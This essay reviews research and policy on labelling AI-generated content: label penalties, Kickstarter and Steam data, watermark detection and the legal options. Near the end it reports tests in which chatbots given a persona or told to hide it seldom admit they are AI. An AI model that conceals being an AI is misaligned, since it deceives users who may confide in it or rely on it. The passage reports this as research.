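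The experiment tested signals of quality on 330 participants, who made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Each group faced three, six or nine lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy score, which was misleading for a third of the lemons because they did well on tests but badly in use. A last group of 30, facing nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which showed which ones were lemons.

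A high score was more useful in some markets than in others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system with a high score was good was

(1 − L)/((1 − L) + L/3)

or about 88% with three lemons, 67% with six and 25% with nine. Participants' results followed the same pattern:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Extra coins per ten decisions with accuracy scores | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.4 | 1.2 |
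| 6 | 23.8 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 8.0 (could be chance) | 0.3 |

The scores helped people choose better systems when they used AI, but did not lead them to use it more. The benefit nearly made up for a doubling of lemons from three to six. With full information, people gained 91.4 coins per ten decisions, or about three extra correct answers. Yet they handed only 57.7% of decisions to a system they could see was right 90% of the time, and so earned about a fifth less than they could have. Telling people that an AI is good doesn't remove all their reluctance to use it.

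Erlei and colleagues fixed the prices and the number of lemons, so their experiment can't show whether developers improve their systems once buyers can compare them. The best evidence comes from other industries. Erlei and colleagues cite research finding that restaurants improved their hygiene after cities made their grades prominent, and that customers moved towards the better-graded ones. Public report cards also changed how healthcare providers behaved, but some responded by selecting patients who would make their results look better. If developers know which score will appear on the label, they may likewise work on the score more than on the product.

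### What happened on Kickstarter and Steam

Kickstarter has required creators to declare their use of AI since 29 August 2023, and each project page shows the declaration in a "Use of AI" section. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, analysed 35,832 projects that ended within about a year before or after that date. They compared the change in funding for projects whose descriptions mentioned AI with the change for all other projects. Before the rule, the two groups had followed similar trends. After it, the AI-related projects' funds fell by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%, relative to the other projects.

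The study measures real money, and its method removes the effect of anything that affected all projects equally. It can't remove the effect of a change that affected only AI projects, such as backers growing tired of AI in late 2023. The AI-related group also includes many projects without a disclosure. About 15% of all projects counted as AI-related, but only about 6% of projects that ended after the rule had a disclosure. Some creators may have mentioned AI in ways the rule didn't cover, and others may have kept quiet about using it. The 39.8% therefore measures the policy's effect on the whole category, which may differ from what a single creator loses by disclosing.

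If a disclosing creator did lose 39.8%, f would be about 0.6. With k = 0.5, disclosing AI use would then pay better than hiding it only if Kickstarter or its users caught at least 57% of hidden use.

Creators also have a reason to use less AI, or to say that they do. After the rule, projects that disclosed AI in a supporting role raised about 74% less than projects with no disclosure, and those that relied on AI for their main output raised about 88% less. Weaker projects may have been more likely to use AI, so these gaps may not be due to disclosure alone. But Wang and Liang also ran an experiment in which 69 people read a real project's disclosure, either as written or edited to describe a different amount of AI use. Willingness to pledge averaged 4.6 out of 7 for light use and 1.9 for heavy use. In similar small experiments, people were more willing to pledge when the disclosure was specific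 rather than vague (4.8 against 3.2) and when it was restrained rather than gushing (4.6 against 3.2).

Steam has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI since January 2024. According to Bazzaz and Cooper, games with a disclosure made up 5.6% of releases in 2024 and 10.3% in 2025. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) puts the 2025 share at about 20% and estimates that games with a disclosure have earned about $660 million in total. Both sources report a steep rise in disclosures, which could come from more use of AI, more honest reporting or both.

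In 508,192 English-language reviews, players recommended games that disclosed generative AI 68.4% of the time. They recommended games with procedural generation, an older technique in which rules written by developers create levels and worlds, 86.3% of the time. The reviews don't show that the label caused this gap. It was much smaller among paid games (78.9% against 86.9%) than among free ones (50.1% against 83.1%), which suggests that many of the disclosed games were cheap and poor. Only 4.7% of the reviews of disclosed games mentioned AI, and about half of those recommended the game.

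*AI as a Democratizing Force* reports a higher figure, a median of 85.9% positive reviews for disclosed games that had at least ten reviews. Both figures can be right, because the first counts every review and the median counts each game once. A few unpopular games with many reviews can therefore lower the first figure. In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews for words such as "AI", "stolen" and "lazy". The rate was 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for unlabelled ones, but the unlabelled group had only 19 games and the difference could be due to chance.

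None of these studies compares games that disclose their use of AI with similar games that use AI but don't disclose it, which is the comparison a developer cares about. Some developers do leave AI use undisclosed. Players reported finding AI art in games that disclosed only AI audio, and one reviewer objected more to the dishonesty than to the AI. The studies also don't compare behaviour before and after 2 August 2026, when the EU duties began, so they can't show what the law has changed.

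### Watermarks and the chance of being caught

The most important quantity in the model for an honest creator is b, the chance that others discover hidden AI use. Watermarks could raise b. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced that future versions of its AI model Claude would watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

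A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would fit equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, it could write "overcast" or "grey". Normally the model chooses between them at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they fit the pattern it produces.

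The check needs enough text to be reliable. Suppose that each free choice fits the key's pattern half the time in ordinary text and 60% of the time in watermarked text. Over 25 choices, watermarked text would average 2.5 more matches than ordinary text, but the number of matches in ordinary text has a standard deviation of 2.5, so the difference is hard to tell from chance. Over 400 choices, the average difference is 40 and the standard deviation is only 10, so the watermark is clear.

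The 200-token minimum in the EU's marking code is meant to protect the quality of short texts. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed the limit with major providers, and that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Anthropic says its own tests found that watermarking had no effect on content, creativity or readability.

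The limits of Claude's watermark matter to anyone deciding whether to hide AI use. Rewriting every word removes the watermark, although light editing probably doesn't. Factual passages and code carry less of it because they leave the model fewer choices. Claude's key can't detect text from other companies' models, and the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

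Even a good detector raises b only if somebody uses it. Suppose that a platform checks half of all posts, 80% of AI posts still carry a readable mark and the detector finds 95% of those. The real chance of detection is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.38

With k = 0.5, the threshold for disclosing is 0.62/0.81 ≈ 0.77, so a creator who would lose more than about 23% from a label is better off hiding AI use. If the platform checked every post, b would be 0.76 and the threshold would fall to about 0.39. Platforms' behaviour therefore matters as much as the watermark's quality. In August, Anthropic had not released its detection tool and said only that one would come soon.

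Wu and colleagues note that Meta introduced its "Imagined with AI" labels in early 2024 and that YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic media. These platforms can reduce the reach of undisclosed AI content or remove it. X, Reddit and Bluesky did not require disclosure when the paper appeared. When a platform detects a mark in AI content and adds the label itself, creators can avoid the label only by removing the mark or using a tool that doesn't add one.

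Anthropic is applying the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the marks will also cover text that developers generate through its programming interface. A European rule will therefore affect how easily readers elsewhere can check for AI, even where no law requires writers to disclose it.

### Editors, silence and "no AI" claims

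Better detection also affects people who have done nothing wrong. A publisher that uses the EU's exemption for reviewed text can leave off the visible label, but the text may still carry a watermark. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, complains that such an article can appear without a label while the watermark flags text that Claude only proofread. On proofreading, Anthropic explains that the watermark can sit only in words Claude chose, so a light correction may leave too little to detect. That reasoning doesn't apply to a translation, where Claude chooses every word.

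The mismatch gives careful publishers a reason to disclose more than the law requires, because any reader with a detector could expose the AI use. Mentioning both the AI and the editor would prevent that surprise, but the publisher would then face at least part of the label penalty that the review was supposed to prevent.

The larger the label penalty, the more checking the exemption encourages. Suppose an article earns €500 and a label would cost 7% of that. Avoiding the label is worth €35, so a publisher that cares only about the label would pay for a €30 review but not a €60 one. A small penalty can justify a quick check of a short article, but a publisher would need another reason to check a long investigation, such as the cost of printing a mistake. Researchers could test this prediction by counting errors in AI-assisted articles before and after August 2026, both at publishers that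 the rule covers and at similar ones that it doesn't.

Creators who use no AI could advertise that, though saying so brought no clear benefit in the earlier experiments. If "no AI" claims become valuable, they will also become more tempting to fake. Watermarks can't verify these claims, because the absence of Claude's mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. To convince buyers, creators would need other evidence, such as drafts, recordings of the work or an independent check.

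## Can a label be honest without penalising good work?

An honest label can penalise good work only slightly, but no tested wording reliably keeps the penalty small. Short notices, precise descriptions of what the AI did and assurances that a person checked the work have each helped in some experiments and failed in others. The moral case for disclosure is strongest when people mistake a chatbot for a person or a generated picture for a photograph. It is much weaker for a text that a person has checked and takes responsibility for.

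### Why people may be owed the truth

Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, argues that hidden chatbots undermine autonomy, the ability to act according to one's own values. Under what Marchegiani calls the intention test, a false belief undermines a choice if it stops people from doing what they intended, as when someone boards a train to Cambridge believing that it goes to Oxford. Under the materiality test, which comes from a 2015 British ruling on medical consent, it does so if a reasonable person in the same position would have taken the truth into account.

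Marchegiani describes a customer who reports a spam post through a help chat. She stays polite to spare the other person's feelings, and she shares personal details because people forget things and use their judgement. Neither reason applies if she is talking to software.

Marchegiani also cites the sales-call experiment, in which telling customers early that the caller was an AI cut purchases by almost 80%. The drop shows that customers care whether the caller is an AI, but not that it is reasonable to care. Some patients would refuse a surgeon because of her sex, and hospitals don't owe them a warning. The argument therefore needs a reason why a reasonable person would care.

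Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, gives several reasons for labelling AI content. People trust photographs because light from the scene produced them, and AI can make pictures that look the same without that link to reality. Language models also make unfamiliar mistakes. A human liar usually has a motive that others can look for, whereas a model can invent a citation without one. Other reasons concern respect for people. If bots flood a site with calls to change the voting system, readers are right to discount them, since an opinion counts in politics partly because a citizen holds it.

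Fisher's most speculative argument starts from the idea that assertions work because listeners expect most speakers to be sincere. If people can't tell which messages come from someone bound by that expectation, they may stop expecting sincerity from anyone.

Fisher also accepts limits that narrow the duty considerably. A video of a cat sprouting wings needs no label, since no reasonable viewer would believe it. Fisher sees no argument for labelling ChatGPT's words when someone pastes them into a post and adopts them, because they have become part of that person's own expression.

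Adopting AI-written words as your own doesn't always remove the need to disclose their source. Sahebi and Montefiore (2026), in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, compare a colleague who tidies meeting notes with ChatGPT without saying so and a family friend who reads out an AI-written eulogy. Both let others believe something false about who did the work. This matters little for the notes, but mourners take a eulogy as a sign of what the speaker thinks and feels. Still, Sahebi and Montefiore think silence could be permissible if the friend was too grief-stricken to write and endorsed the words.

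Ordinary writers and readers disagree about which uses of AI are too trivial to disclose. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), one participant wanted people to admit using AI "for anything", while another thought it "doesn't matter to the reader". Some participants didn't disclose their AI use because they feared how readers would react.

### An unlabelled reply that comforts someone

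Suppose someone writes to an online support service about a death in the family. A chatbot replies, and the person mistakes it for a volunteer and feels better. A label would have removed some of that comfort.

The experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that an honest AI label would make a person feel less heard, but still about as heard as after a truthfully labelled reply from a stranger.

Honesty removes only the part of the reply's value that rests on a false belief. The person thought somebody had read the message and cared enough to answer, and nobody had. If they wrote in order to reach another human, the reply fails the intention test as plainly as the wrong train does. The friend with the AI-written eulogy at least had feelings of their own behind the words.

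A service that conceals its use of AI can't know in advance that the person will be better off or would agree to it afterwards, as a defender of silence might argue. The person may confide things meant only for a human, or rely on an imaginary volunteer instead of calling a friend. AI support can also help without concealment. In the simulation by Raveendhran and Foulk, people felt less anxious after support they thought came from AI.

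An honest notice still disadvantages people who would close the chat on seeing it and have nobody else to write to. The comfort experiments can't show how many people would leave, because their participants were paid or recruited. If many would, the better remedy is to make the notice less off-putting, for instance by saying what the chatbot can help with and how to reach a person.

### What an origin label leaves out

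One argument against universal labels is that they give readers little information. Mitrevska and colleagues observe that a source label supplies a category but no evidence about the work. "AI-generated" applies both to an article that an expert has checked and to a page of invented citations, so a reader who discounts both loses some of the benefit of the checked article.

A true label can also mislead. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) report in *Understanding AI transparency*, a research summary for the EU's AI Office, that people often take "AI-generated" to mean AI did everything, even when it did only part of the work.

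The AI consultant Kelly Webb-Davies argues in *AI disclosure? Maybe it's nunya* (2025) that AI use is the writer's own business, pointing to people's bias against AI writing. A universal duty to disclose would also burden some writers more than others. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* that AI help is most useful to people with language barriers or weaker writing skills. These people would therefore have to disclose it most often.

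Suppose a newspaper has no photograph of a real flood and illustrates an accurate report with a realistic AI-generated picture. Readers use news photographs as evidence, so they would take this one to show which streets were under water. Fisher compares photographs with drawings, which people treat as somebody's account of an event. The generated picture looks like a photograph but is worth no more than a drawing as evidence. Its origin is therefore part of its quality, and a label would inform readers about that quality even though the story is true and the picture is well made.

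The objection to origin labels holds for most text but fails for anything people treat as a recording. Even there, "AI-generated" may be the wrong wording. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, that label reduced correct judgements of true claims by about five points. The Society of Professional Journalists' code, which *Unspectacular Feed* cites, calls for clear labels on illustrations and reenactments. The label "Illustration, not a photograph" would correct the reader's mistake and give less reason to doubt the story. Researchers could easily compare the two wordings.

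### "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated"

The creative-writing experiments by Raj and colleagues found that admitting to AI help cost a story as much as crediting it to AI alone. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports a more graded result for comments that made arguments, some of them fallacious. The average ratings of the commenter were:

| Label on the comment | Trust | Overall evaluation |
|---|---|---|
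| Human | 3.69 | 3.91 |
| Human + AI | 3.39 | 3.63 |
| AI + human | 3.06 | 3.23 |
| AI | 2.93 | 3.15 |
| None | 2.83 | 3.11 |

Naming the human first raised trust by about 0.3 points, although the confidence intervals for the two mixed labels overlap slightly. Comments with the plain AI label were trusted no less than unlabelled ones. The table shows a bonus for human comments rather than a penalty for AI, as in the advertising study by Zhang and Gosline. An anonymous commenter who admits using AI may therefore lose little trust, but one who claims to have used none would gain some, whether or not the claim is true.

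In advertising, *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports three laboratory experiments in which stronger wording about automation did more harm to an ad's perceived authenticity and to people's attitudes. The abstract gives no sample or effect sizes, so this is only tentative evidence.

The label "AI-assisted" is also vague. It can describe a corrected comma or a complete draft, and writers who fear the stronger label will use it for both.

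### Stating the share of AI work

A percentage would leave less room for that. Nakano and colleagues had 261 people in Japan read four texts each, from a set of 18 that included an encyclopedia entry, an apology and a letter to a friend in hospital. Participants rated each text's author. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited some share of the text, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, highlighted the sentences attributed to AI and asked them to rate the author again. GPT-4o had written all the texts, so only the stated share varied.

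Across 990 ratings, authors were rated lower on all five measures, including trustworthiness, competence and likability, as the stated AI share rose. At the same stated share, people who wrote personal messages lost about a third of a point more on trustworthiness, on a seven-point scale, than people who wrote descriptive texts. They also lost about half a point more on caring, but about 0.3 points less on competence, on the same scale. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

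Readers' comments suggest that stating a low AI share helps. Shares below 50% made up five of the eleven levels, or 45% of the ratings, but they drew 125 of the 183 comments (68%) that described the AI use as appropriate or merely helpful. A writer who used a little AI should therefore lose less by stating the share than by accepting a label that implies full automation, although the experiment did not test a plain label. A low share may not help with an apology, since one reader objected to AI there "even just a little".

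Participants rated the same author before and after the disclosure, which may have encouraged them to change their answers. The bigger difficulty is measuring the AI's share of the work. If a person writes an outline, a model drafts from it and the person rewrites half, nobody can say what percentage is AI work. Describing what the AI did avoids false precision, and there is some evidence that it works. In Wang and Liang's Kickstarter experiments, backers were more willing to pledge after specific disclosures than after vague ones.

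### More detail or less in news

Specific need not mean long. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, each reader first saw four news articles with no notice about AI. One group then read eight articles with a one-line notice, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group's notices listed what the AI had done, gave an assurance that human editors had reviewed the article and invited readers to report errors. The researchers dropped six of the 40 readers because they had missed the notices in at least one session. The remaining 34 gave these results:

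| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Sources checked per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed notice did worst despite its assurance about human review. The drop in subscriptions is based on very few people, though. The percentages are consistent with a group of 18 readers who each decided twice and said yes ten times in all. Everyone also read the unlabelled articles first, so tiredness or boredom may have contributed to the drop.

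Twenty-two readers said they preferred the detailed notice, and 11 preferred the short one. A publisher that followed this stated preference could still lose subscribers. Fifteen readers suggested a short notice with more detail a click away. This might satisfy both groups, but the experiment didn't test it.

This result is hard to reconcile with Altay and Gilardi's headline experiment, in which the penalty disappeared when people learned that a journalist had been involved. The order of the information may explain part of the difference. The detailed notices described the AI's role first and the human editors later, whereas Altay and Gilardi's milder definitions began with the journalist. The graded ratings in *Label Over Logic?* would fit that explanation, but a direct test would have to swap the order of the same sentences.

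### Crediting the altered parts of a picture

Labels on pictures can be more exact, because creators can point to the part that AI changed. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a system in which creators mark the altered region, state the technique and purpose, and can attach the source image. Viewers can inspect the record or blur the altered region. The system also runs its own AI detector as a check.

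One study tested detailed disclosure of AI edits with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using images about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Creators said it helped them explain their choices precisely, and viewers became more aware that AI can alter part of a real photograph. Viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust what the image showed. That may be the right response, since an honest account of an edit doesn't prove that the event happened. The study was too small to measure whether detailed disclosure reduces the label penalty.

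Interviews from an earlier stage of the project show why creators might want detailed credit. One magazine designer had used AI to extend images to fit a layout but hadn't disclosed it, fearing that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. Detailed credit also has a drawback for some creators, who regard their prompts as private creative work.

### Before or after

A label shown after the work lets people form their own impression first. In *What's Behind the Magic?* (2025), audiences watched a live dance performance with AI-generated visuals. Some heard about the technology before the show and others only afterwards. Those told afterwards gave higher ratings on questions about artistic merit, while those told beforehand were more likely to say that the visuals looked random.

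This is weaker evidence for late labels than it seems. The second group filled in the survey before hearing about the AI, so the study compares people who knew with people who didn't. Late disclosure can still lower ratings. Nakano's readers marked authors down after finishing the text, and *Beauty Is Human* cites an experiment in which people lowered their rating of a picture they had rated blind. Kerim and colleagues report that a label shown before an ad does more harm than a later one, again without figures.

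Telling people early has practical advantages too. In *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study with sighted and blind people, most participants wanted the notice first. One said a screen reader would otherwise talk over the video's sound. Another preferred to be told afterwards, because an early label creates "a bias in people's mind".

The harm from a late AI label depends on the setting. Viewers lose little when an animated film is labelled in the credits, because they can still decide what they think of it. Someone who learns only at the end of a conversation that the listener was a chatbot has already confided in it and can no longer choose not to.

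### Checks and certificates

Information about quality addresses the problem more directly, but its results are also mixed. A doctor's involvement raised trust in one of the earlier experiments but not in another. Accuracy scores helped people pick better AI systems but did not lead them to use AI more often.

Labels can also describe how a system behaves. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a warning about flattery lowered users' trust in the chatbot, while the plain AI notice had no detectable effect. Such a warning gives users information they can act on, though it did not make them measurably more willing to repair their quarrels.

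Miotto and Helberger, commenting on the first draft of the EU's code, proposed a "quality" label that would explain how AI was used and what safeguards applied. They cite a 2023 study by Scharowski and colleagues, which found that certification labels can increase trust in AI and willingness to use it. That extra trust is useful only if the certificate is accurate. In the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, a third of the bad systems had misleadingly high scores, and a certificate based on those scores would have steered people towards bad systems.

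### Four rules a legislator could choose

A legislator could require labels on all AI content, require them only where people could be deceived, rely on hidden marks that people can check, or label quality instead of origin. Applied to the uses in the experiments, the rules would work roughly like this:

| Use | Label everything | Label where people could be deceived | Hidden mark, shown on request | Label quality |
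|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that offers comfort | Yes | Yes, if users could take it for a person | Only if the user asks | Safety tests, but not who is speaking |
| Realistic AI picture of an event | Yes | Yes | Only if the viewer checks | Whether anyone verified the event |
| AI health article checked by an expert | Yes | No | Only if the reader checks | "Checked by", with a name |
| AI short story | Yes | No, unless it claims a human author | Only if the reader checks | Little to certify |

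Labelling all AI-generated content is a simple rule, and it serves people who care about human origin for its own sake. China's rules come closest to this, and South Korea is considering labels on all AI-generated photos and videos, whether or not they could deceive anyone. Fisher suspects that platforms may be unable to sort plausible content from implausible, in which case labelling all of it would be better than labelling none. But honest work then carries the same notice as fakes, and by the cost-benefit formula, the label does more harm as the share of honest work grows.

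**One option is to label only content that could deceive people.** The IAB (2026), whose members include more than 700 media companies, brands and agencies, takes this approach in the second version of its voluntary advertising framework. The framework calls for a label when AI involvement could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or human-made. PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%* (2026) gives examples. A retailer must label pictures of its furniture generated from prompts, but a supplement company can put a photograph of its real product in an AI-generated kitchen without a label. A racing champion's authorised voice clone needs a label if it narrates a recreated race as though he had recorded it that day, but not if it reads an ordinary script. Headlines, product descriptions and blog posts are generally exempt, although false claims in them remain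 illegal.

The IAB has an interest in fewer labels, and its use of evidence reflects that. It relies on a finding from New York University's Stern business school that disclosure cut clicks on ads by 31.5%. It also reports that 73% of younger consumers said disclosure would either make them more likely to buy or make no difference. That figure combines two different answers and measures only what people say they would do.

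The framework also lets advertisers decide whether to label an ad, and they know that a label could reduce clicks by nearly a third. Caroline Giegerich, who led the work, told AdExchanger in *IAB's new AI regulations give advertisers a starting point* that the line between acceptable enhancement and deception is the "core tension" in writing such rules. Outside checks would matter more under this framework than under a universal rule, where an inspector needs to establish only that AI made the content.

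The IAB and Marchegiani both appeal to a reasonable person, but the IAB asks whether the content would mislead that person, while Marchegiani asks whether the person would want to know about the AI use before deciding. PPC Land cites a Pew survey in which 76% of American adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell AI-made content from human-made content. By Marchegiani's test, that is some reason to label even a harmless short story. The IAB's rule doesn't require a label for the sake of readers who would enjoy the story less, or skip it, if they knew nobody wrote it.

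Marking AI content invisibly and showing the mark on request lets people who care about origin find out and spares everyone else the label. This works only if the marks survive and platforms read them. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard origin signals, and the platforms commonly stripped the signals after upload. Only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified carried a platform's label.

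Asking a chatbot whether it is an AI is no more dependable. In tests reported in *Disclosure By Design* (2026), text models almost always disclosed that they were AI when asked. For most of them, the rate fell below 50% when their instructions included a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane. When instructed to hide it, every text model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Relying on people to ask also fails someone writing to a support service at night, who has no reason to ask.

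Labels could describe the quality of content instead of its origin. A line stating that a named nutritionist checked an article is useful whether a person or a model wrote it, and it gives AI developers and human writers the same reason to get things right. But somebody has to pay for the checking and police false claims, and small publishers may not be able to afford it. A quality label also can't replace an origin label when it matters who is speaking, as with a eulogy or a volunteer's reply.

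Legislators can combine these rules, as the EU already does. It requires notices on chatbots and hidden marks in files, but exempts text that a responsible editor has reviewed. Because reviewed text can appear without a label, readers can't tell it from unreviewed AI text that a publisher has illegally left unlabelled. If publishers who use the exemption had to print who reviewed the text, readers would be able to tell the difference without an AI label.
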